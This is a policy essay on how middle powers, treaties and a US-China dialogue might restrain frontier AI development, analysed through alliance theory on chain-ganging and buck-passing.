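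Most allies also do not want to depend completely on the likely winner. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief on American AI policy, describes growing interest in "digital sovereignty", or national control over AI infrastructure, among close partners of the United States. These partners fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems they rely on and force a diplomatic agreement. A state with this fear may join the American bloc for its chips while building alternatives, or look for partners among the middle powers.

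Allies can sign the same declaration either to balance against China or to bandwagon with the United States. If China began to overtake the United States in AI, an ally that had signed out of fear of China would have more reason to tighten its controls, while one that had signed for access to the best chips and models would have a reason to start talking to Beijing.

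## Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

Countries that don't want to rely on Washington or Beijing could try to restrain AI development together. Advocates usually call them middle powers, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that scholars disagree on what the term means. The usual candidates include Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the European Union (EU). None of them could single-handedly make an American or Chinese developer stop, and none is strong enough to command the others. In that respect they resemble the European powers in Christensen and Snyder's theory more closely than the members of the American bloc do.

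A coalition of middle powers would only partly resemble the alliance between France and Russia in 1914, because its members would be acting in a world with two much stronger powers. According to *Capability club*, published by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, the United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge AI models, against 13 from all other countries. A middle power that loses faith in its partners can therefore turn to a superpower for protection, an option France and Russia did not have.

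### Closing the market to untested AI

In an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary, summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers use their combined markets as leverage. They think voluntary promises by AI companies are inadequate. Under their proposal, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would allow a company's AI into their markets only if the company tested it before release and accepted independent audits. These countries could also share testing facilities and report dangerous incidents to one another. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on red lines for frontier AI, with a June 2027 summit in Geneva in mind.

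The plan builds on a call that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed, apparently *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president published it in September with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks for mandatory testing, and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

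Several countries the plan needs were missing at the start. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees, and nobody from South Korea or Brazil was among the original signatories either. India, Japan and South Korea did sign the American-led San Francisco Declaration two months later. Governments give up very little by signing either document, so the signatures are weak evidence of what they would do under pressure. Still, LaForge and Orr would have to recruit governments that have so far been quicker to join Washington's project.

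Recent attempts to use economic pressure against Washington give mixed evidence. When President Trump threatened to invade Greenland, European leaders said they were ready to retaliate on trade, and he settled for a security pact. But Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* also credits a severe reaction in financial markets, so it's hard to know how much the European threat achieved. The global minimum tax on companies is less encouraging. Governments agreed on a 15 percent rate in 2021, but the effort unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

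### If India leaves

Suppose the EU, Japan and India agree to admit only tested AI. An American developer earns 50 a year in the EU, 30 in Japan and 20 in India (all numbers are invented). Testing would delay its releases, costing it 75 a year. Refusing would cost it 100, so it submits to the tests.

If India leaves the agreement, the developer would still lose 80 by refusing, so it submits anyway. India therefore has a good reason to pass the buck, because Indians still get the safer products and India avoids a quarrel with Washington. The EU and Japan can't do the same, because the developer would refuse if either left.

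If the developer starts to think AGI is close, it has more to lose from testing, because a delay might lose it the race. The value of a year's sales stays the same.

| Cost of testing to the developer | Members the coalition needs | Result if India leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | The EU and Japan | The developer still submits to the tests |
| 90 | All three | The developer refuses |
| 120 | More than these three | The developer was going to refuse anyway |

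As AGI seems to get closer, India's help is at first unnecessary, then essential, and finally useless. A coalition of this kind is most cohesive in the middle stage, when no member can assume that the others will succeed without it. But a superpower can also break the coalition most easily at that stage, because it has to win over only one member.

Suppose the tests are worth 5 to each member because they make a disaster less likely, and American tariffs cost each member 2. If the developer refuses the tests, each member that has closed its market also loses 8 by doing without the AI. If all three members hold firm, the developer accepts and each member gains 3. If India leaves, the developer refuses, and the EU and Japan each lose 10 until they reopen their markets, while India neither gains nor loses. This is a Stag Hunt, so India stays if it trusts its partners to stay.

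Washington could then offer India chips worth 4 to leave, which is more than the 3 India gains by staying. The EU and Japan also gain 3 each from the agreement, so together they could offer India up to 6 to stay, and Washington would have to offer more than 9. But the EU and Japan would each like the other to make the offer, so they might pass the buck on rescuing the agreement.

The example assumes that the developer cares mainly about sales. If the American government expected a decisive advantage, it could cover the developer's losses or forbid it to comply, and then even a much larger market might not be enough to get it to comply.

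### Building instead of restraining

Japan and India may have stayed away from the leaders' call because they have different priorities. ECFR says most middle powers are currently uninterested in regulating AI together, citing Japan's innovation-focused law and India's light-touch rules. It recommends starting with a club that builds AI. Members would share computing power and fund joint research into cheaper ways to build frontier AI. The EU would open its planned AI gigafactories, a €20 billion program of large computing centers, to partners that contributed money and gave Europeans access to their own computing power.

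A club like this would not restrain anyone, and if it succeeded, rivals would have another frontier developer to worry about. It could help a restraint coalition indirectly, because countries with good AI of their own would lose less by shutting out American products. But the policy writer Anton Leicht estimates that it would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, as reported in the introduction to an interview with him (Reed 2026). Leicht thinks they could find the money but probably won't, because they would be borrowing it for a speculative venture that the United States could obstruct.

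*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that followed this advice would benefit from models built by others, but it would also lose more from a ban on them. In the example, that loss would be well above 8.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest case for cooperation, arguing that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom to choose between them. That freedom helps them bargain over prices and terms. Restraint is harder because it means turning down both suppliers at once. If the EU excluded an untested American model but bought an untested Chinese one, it would punish the American company without making anyone safer.

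### When time seems short

Market pressure doesn't depend on all four beliefs that went together in 1914, most clearly not on the belief that failure is beyond repair. It appeals to a government that thinks its own contribution matters, can live with American tariffs, and expects to have time to try something else if this fails. Negotiating common tests would take months at least, and a company might not feel the loss of sales until well after that.

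Middle powers may have less time than they think. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that they underestimate how fast AI is progressing and that global volatility could follow. If he is right, some governments favor slow measures because they wrongly believe they have time, as Stalin did in 1939, and they could be as surprised as he was. A shock would probably speed up diplomacy. The IPS Journal article notes that governments swiftly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. However, it is much easier to set up an agency quickly than to change the plans of a developer that thinks it is about to win.

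A government that no longer trusted market pressure might seek protection. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, seems to be keeping this option open. In January 2026 he urged middle powers to unite against stronger states, and in September he signed the leaders' call. Between those dates, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI. At a policy meeting in Ottawa that week, an adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser sensibly wanted a coalition first, but every potential member could also say that a call from its own government would achieve nothing.

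Forethought, a research organization, has described one form protection might take. Middle powers would keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in exchange for continued access to frontier AI. Because they might fear that the United States would break the deal once it had superintelligence, Forethought suggests giving allies kill switches that could destroy American data centers if the allies lost access. It credits this idea to the AI Futures Project.

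This would solve one alliance problem but create another. If the allies had to use the switches together, Washington could cut off one ally at a time, and most of the others would probably be unwilling to sacrifice their own access to punish Washington. If any ally could use a switch alone, the most frightened one could destroy systems that all the others relied on.

Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers are in a strong position to bargain. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges safety advocates to shift their focus from global governance to national interests. Such advice can be partly self-fulfilling, since a country in India's position will leave a coalition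 it expects to fail.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Some advocates of preventing superintelligence have proposed much harsher measures for middle powers. Members of their proposed treaty would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty. If a country did dangerous AI research without submitting to inspection, members would tighten their export controls, then impose targeted sanctions and broad embargoes, and finally isolate it economically. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

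The middle-power treaty could use the inspection system from the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, but it is meant to work without the United States or China at first. It would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then no country would have to impose sanctions, so none would risk facing a superpower almost alone.

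The EU, Japan and India together have roughly a quarter of the world's output and a quarter of its people. The treaty could probably still take effect without Japan, but not without India, because the remaining members would have less than a tenth of the world's people. In the market example, the others could do without India. For export controls, Japan might be the hardest to replace because of its chipmaking equipment. Which member has the best excuse to pass the buck therefore depends on the measure, which gives a coalition some reason to use several at once.

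The proposal assumes that the first country to fully automate AI research would gain a lead that only grows. It also assumes that each new member makes joining more attractive, because staying out means losing more trade. Eventually the treaty would be strong enough that either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and both might then prefer cooperation to racing. This is supposed to happen before either superpower expects to win.

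The timing of sanctions is the weakest part of the proposal. The treaty's supporters accept that a superpower close to superintelligence might endure complete economic isolation for a chance at total victory. Sanctions are therefore most likely to work early, when few governments are frightened enough to impose them. Later, when more governments would be willing, sanctions may no longer work, and members would have only sabotage or force left.

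The treaty deals with buck-passing by having all members escalate together at red lines agreed in advance. This would also spread any retaliation among them, so a target would find it harder to make an example of one member, but a member that opposed an attack would be less likely to escape it. The problem is worse if a single member can invoke the right of self-defense, because that member would decide whether to strike and all of them would share the retaliation.

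A treaty could copy Bismarck's condition for helping Austria by having members share the burden of retaliation only if they had approved the measure that provoked it. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, because the target of a measure might hope to block its approval. But promises to act automatically aren't completely reliable either, since France and Russia didn't keep theirs in 1912.

### Thresholds declared in advance

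Another proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence tries to combine an international institution with the threat of sabotage in MAIM. The institution would gather most frontier computing power into a few closely watched sites, far from large populations. A minority of its members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off dangerous computing there or elsewhere. As a last resort, any state with suitable weapons could strike the sites on its own.

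The off-switch is the more promising half because it doesn't depend on unanimity or on one government's courage. In a hypothetical coalition of ten members that judge the evidence independently, each member has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and a 50 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous project.

| Members needed to act | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Chance of acting on a real danger |
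|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | 95% |
| 6 of 10 | Almost 0% | 38% |

Letting three members act avoids most of the false alarms without giving up much protection. But real governments would share intelligence and influence one another, so they would often make the same mistake at the same time, which makes the 1 percent figure too optimistic. They might also recognize a danger and still wait for others to vote first. Even so, the difference between the first two rows is a good reason to prefer a shared switch to a national right to strike. The proposal includes both, so a state that lost the vote could still fire its missiles.

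No such institution exists, so supporters want France, Britain and other willing European states to prepare for one by warning everybody in advance that they might intervene if, for example, AI systems took over a large part of AI research outside a cooperative framework. These states would begin with market restrictions and then escalate much as in MAIM. Early warnings would give other governments time to understand the danger and negotiate, which seems better than revealing the threat during a crisis.

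The thresholds would be deliberately vague, so that no state had to attack just to protect its credibility. Vagueness would also let France hold back if the evidence was poor. But France's partners would not know when they might be drawn into a confrontation with the United States, which many of them depend on for defense. They could reasonably ask France to tell them the precise thresholds in private while keeping them vague in public.

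France and Britain have nuclear weapons and would be the natural states to issue such a warning, but neither signed the leaders' call when it was launched. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister promised to lead work on a global agreement, but supporting diplomacy is a much smaller commitment than threatening an ally's data centers. Other European states that relied on a Franco-British threat would be leaving the most dangerous part of the work to two governments that have not offered to do it.

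## A regime led by the United States and China

A coalition led by the United States and China would avoid the middle powers' main weakness. The two countries build most frontier AI, so they could stop most of the dangerous work by stopping their own, and together they could put heavy pressure on almost anyone else. But if only two states matter, Christensen and Snyder's theory may not apply. Their figure shows neither chain-ganging nor buck-passing in bipolar systems, whatever leaders believe about attack and defense.

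### Why two powers should avoid both errors

In Waltz's view, a superpower avoids both chain-ganging and buck-passing because it doesn't need small allies and can't leave its rival to them. But a superpower that knows only it can stop its rival will be tempted to answer every move the rival makes, so Waltz expected superpowers to "overreact" to threats in the periphery, among smaller and weaker states.

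These claims seem to conflict, since a superpower that doesn't need small allies has little reason to fight for them. Christensen and Snyder think the tension is easy to resolve. In a bipolar system, nothing in the periphery can add much to either superpower's strength, so a superpower should defend a small ally only in proportion to the power at stake. They call this limited liability too, although here it is sensible policy and not a way of shifting the burden. They describe bipolarity as "an ameliorator rather than a panacea" and admit that Cold War leaders sometimes did much more for small allies, which they blame on domestic politics and mistaken ideas.

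The American record mostly supports them. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley found five possible cases since 1945 in which allies drew the United States into a conflict: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considered even these far from clear-cut. He argues that the United States avoided most entanglement because its power and many allies let it use loopholes in its promises and play allies' demands off against one another.

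Bipolarity can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five cases date from after the Soviet collapse. Vietnam looks more like the overreaction Waltz feared, since the United States fought a long war over a country that could have added very little to Soviet or Chinese power.

Two of Beckley's cases concern Taiwan, where the argument about the periphery fits AI worst. Taiwan's army hardly affects the balance between the United States and China, but its chip factories might. A superpower that needed those factories to stay in an AI race would depend on a small partner, which is what bipolarity was supposed to prevent. If American leaders thought the race would be decisive, they could have as strong a reason to rescue Taiwan as Russia had to rescue France in 1914. However, a war over the factories could easily destroy what the United States needed from Taiwan.

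### What a decisive lead would do to nuclear safety

Christensen and Snyder also thought that secure nuclear arsenals might make each power safe enough to avoid both chain-ganging and buck-passing, even in a system with many powers. A state that can still destroy an attacker after a first strike can protect itself whatever happens to its allies. It does not need to follow a reckless partner into war, and there is less need for anyone to counter a neighbor's growing army.

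A decisive AI advantage would undo this if it let one state disarm another or block its missiles. There are good reasons to doubt that AI could do so, but alliances might change as soon as leaders feared it. Suppose Chinese leaders came to believe that an American AI project would make their arsenal useless within two years. They would want help stopping it, and Russia would be an obvious partner because the same AI would threaten Russian missiles. Each country might hope that the other would take the risk of sabotaging the project. But if they thought sabotage could succeed only if both took part, they might commit to acting together.

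This possibility is speculative, but it exposes a problem with applying Christensen and Snyder's figure to AI. The figure treats the number of great powers and the perceived ease of attack as separate questions. Only two countries lead in AI, but nine have nuclear weapons. If governments believed that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, several more of them would have a vital interest in the outcome, which would push a bipolar contest toward a multipolar one.

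### How bipolar is AI?

AI development looks bipolar in figures from the European Council on Foreign Relations, which put about 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity in the United States and China. But the combined share doesn't show the gap between the two countries. Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both men have reasons to exaggerate, but if they are right and the gap is growing, AI may be closer to having one great power than two.

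Countries that don't build frontier AI themselves, such as the Netherlands and Japan, could still stop a project by holding up the supply of chips. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so these countries are unlikely to lose this power soon.

The table gives a rough count, based on a judgment about which states matter for each task. No source has applied the theory this way.

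| Task | States that matter most | What the theory suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Building frontier AI | The United States and China | Neither error |
| Cutting off chips and equipment | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Either error, depending on beliefs |
| Sabotaging a project | Any state with very good hackers or spies | Either error, depending on beliefs |
| Inspecting a superpower's data centers | Mainly the other superpower | Neither error |

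So AI may be bipolar for the states building it but multipolar for those trying to restrain it. How much this matters depends on which state is being restrained. If the United States secretly broke an agreement with China, China would be the main state able to respond and could not expect another to do so. If a smaller country were hiding an AI project, the United States and China could each wait for the other to act, and several of their allies could wait for both.

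### An agreement that brings in the allies

Barnett asks what must remain true for governments to be able to restrain AI later if they want to. He bases his plan on the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. States would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers train dangerous systems with fewer chips. Each state would verify that its rivals were doing the same. People could keep using existing AI. The United States and China could start the agreement, and each would bring in its own allies.

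This arrangement would partly solve buck-passing, because every ally would have a patron responsible for its conduct. But the patron would also be the state least inclined to punish that ally, and it might benefit from a secret project on the ally's territory. Data centers in third countries already cause this kind of trouble, and the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips also covers shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Each superpower would probably insist on inspecting the other's allies. Countries close to neither would have no obvious enforcer.

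Barnett thinks the members could manage a few holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure, or by threatening force. They might fail if the holdouts had enough untracked chips for a large training run. Governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it began, and even willing members might refuse to open military data centers. If nobody trusted the monitoring equipment, states could switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors check, but they would lose the economic benefits of the AI they already had.

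The number of possible holdouts would also grow. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,200 after four years at the slowest rate, or about 28 after two years at the fastest. Both figures assume that the chips and the length of the training run stay the same. A project that only two countries can manage now could then be within reach of dozens.

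A finished system would be even harder to contain. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the files for the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. A government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Barnett thinks that developing such a model would be almost impossible to reverse, but that states could fix a lack of enforcement.

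So the theory's prediction for bipolarity applies only for a limited time. An agreement made soon would have to restrain two main builders, but a later one might depend on a large group of governments that could chain-gang or pass the buck. Restricting research would delay this shift, and Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. He recommends acting early because governments may not recognize when restraint stops being possible.

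### Reassuring the side that is behind

If the United States kept building and stayed ahead, it would have to persuade China not to attack the project. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States could promise not to "trample" its adversaries, that is, not to use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival as states.

Governments usually make promises believable by giving themselves something to lose. A president who breaks a public commitment, for example, may suffer for it at home or abroad. Patell and Guest see two reasons why this works badly here. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that China would need to believe a promise about a future in which the United States was far stronger, and a penalty that seems large today might seem trivial then. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that leaders and their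 aims change. China could trust a president completely and still fear the next one, or fear what absolute power might do to the same one.

Voters and foreign governments might not enforce the promise either. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary if the United States seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings with the country that broke it, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need anything from them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to trample others afterward.

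They are more optimistic about cases where China is uncertain. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence. In an invented example, suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of each at 50 percent, given the ones before it. They would then see a 12.5 percent chance of China losing its independence. If they would tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent without starting a war, the United States could avoid one by reducing the last chance from 50 to 40 percent. If they were sure that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the last chance would have to fall to 10 percent. An American promise of restraint might also need to last only until China expected to catch up.

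This is a good argument for making promises early, while uncertainty is still large. It also means American officials make their task harder when they boast that their lead is growing.

Allies complicate the argument. If the United States gave up the ability to overpower China, Japan and Taiwan might worry that it had also given up the ability to protect them. This would be an unusual form of Glenn Snyder's dilemma, because a promise to an adversary would make an ally more afraid of abandonment. Yet allies who worry about an American kill switch would have reason to welcome limits on American power. They could help guarantee the promise if it also covered them.

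### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are discussing something much more modest. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

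Trump ruled out going further. As Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" to its rival. An agreement like Barnett's would require the United States to slow down and to open up to China.

Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent listed his aims for the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarizes them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and establishing the incident channel. The leaders met on November 19, the day the new chip restrictions took effect. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures against the restrictions.

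Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as translated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that this account mentions no limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

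On November 24, ahead of the next round of the dialogue, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that it discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date of that round as November 27.

A rule about human involvement in military operations would not stop anyone from building AGI, because a country could keep a person in charge of every missile and still train any AI system it liked. Neither the United States nor China has explained how it would check that the other was complying, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

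The incident channel could be more useful to a future restraint coalition. If someone sabotaged a Chinese data center, Washington could use the channel to deny responsibility or to say that an ally had acted without its approval. Beijing might not believe Washington, but without the channel it would have even less reason to spare the states that had stayed out of the sabotage.

### Do these leaders expect a decisive advantage?

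Neither government is behaving as though AI will settle their rivalry soon. Trump describes a US lead of a year or two that he means to keep. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. That plan would be strange if he expected the race to be over by then, unless he also expected to have won it. China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy while it develops its own. If it expected the race to be over in two years, it would presumably take every chip it could get.

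These decisions are better evidence than speeches, since boasts about American technology appeal to Trump's audience at home and Xi loses nothing by endorsing human control. But the decisions could also come from ordinary commercial pressure or from officials who disagree with one another, and we can't tell from them what either leader hears in private.

Christensen and Snyder traced beliefs about war partly to the last major war. To think about AI, officials and commentators are drawing on other contests. Berkowitz reports that some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That comparison suits the danger of an accident between two countries that already have the weapon, but it is less helpful if the danger is that one of them gets it first.

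Trade may be an even stronger influence. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the September dialogue, also deal with tariffs and investment. A government that loses a round of trade talks can usually bargain again the next year. Officials who think about AI in the same way would not feel the urgency that made Russia invade East Prussia before its army was ready.

A demonstration of a single AI system could change a government's beliefs about AGI within weeks, whereas it took four years of trench warfare to change Europe's beliefs about attack and defense. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, which found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

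Christensen and Snyder also attributed such beliefs to the influence of armed forces that preferred offensive strategies. AI developers may have a similar interest in claiming that AI will be decisive. The claim can attract investors, win government contracts and make regulation seem to help China. The Pentagon has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Bessent's argument suits the developers well, since he says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

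The comparison with generals is limited because the AI industry has no single interest in the way that officers had an interest in attack. A government that took seriously the claim that AGI is decisive might seize control of the companies or shut their projects down. Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November saying it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Companies that sell chips to China, by contrast, do better if governments think the technology is not decisive.

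Developers' commercial claims could still mislead a rival. If Chinese officials treat American companies as part of the American state, they may take a company's promise to investors about an unbeatable new system as a statement of Washington's intentions.
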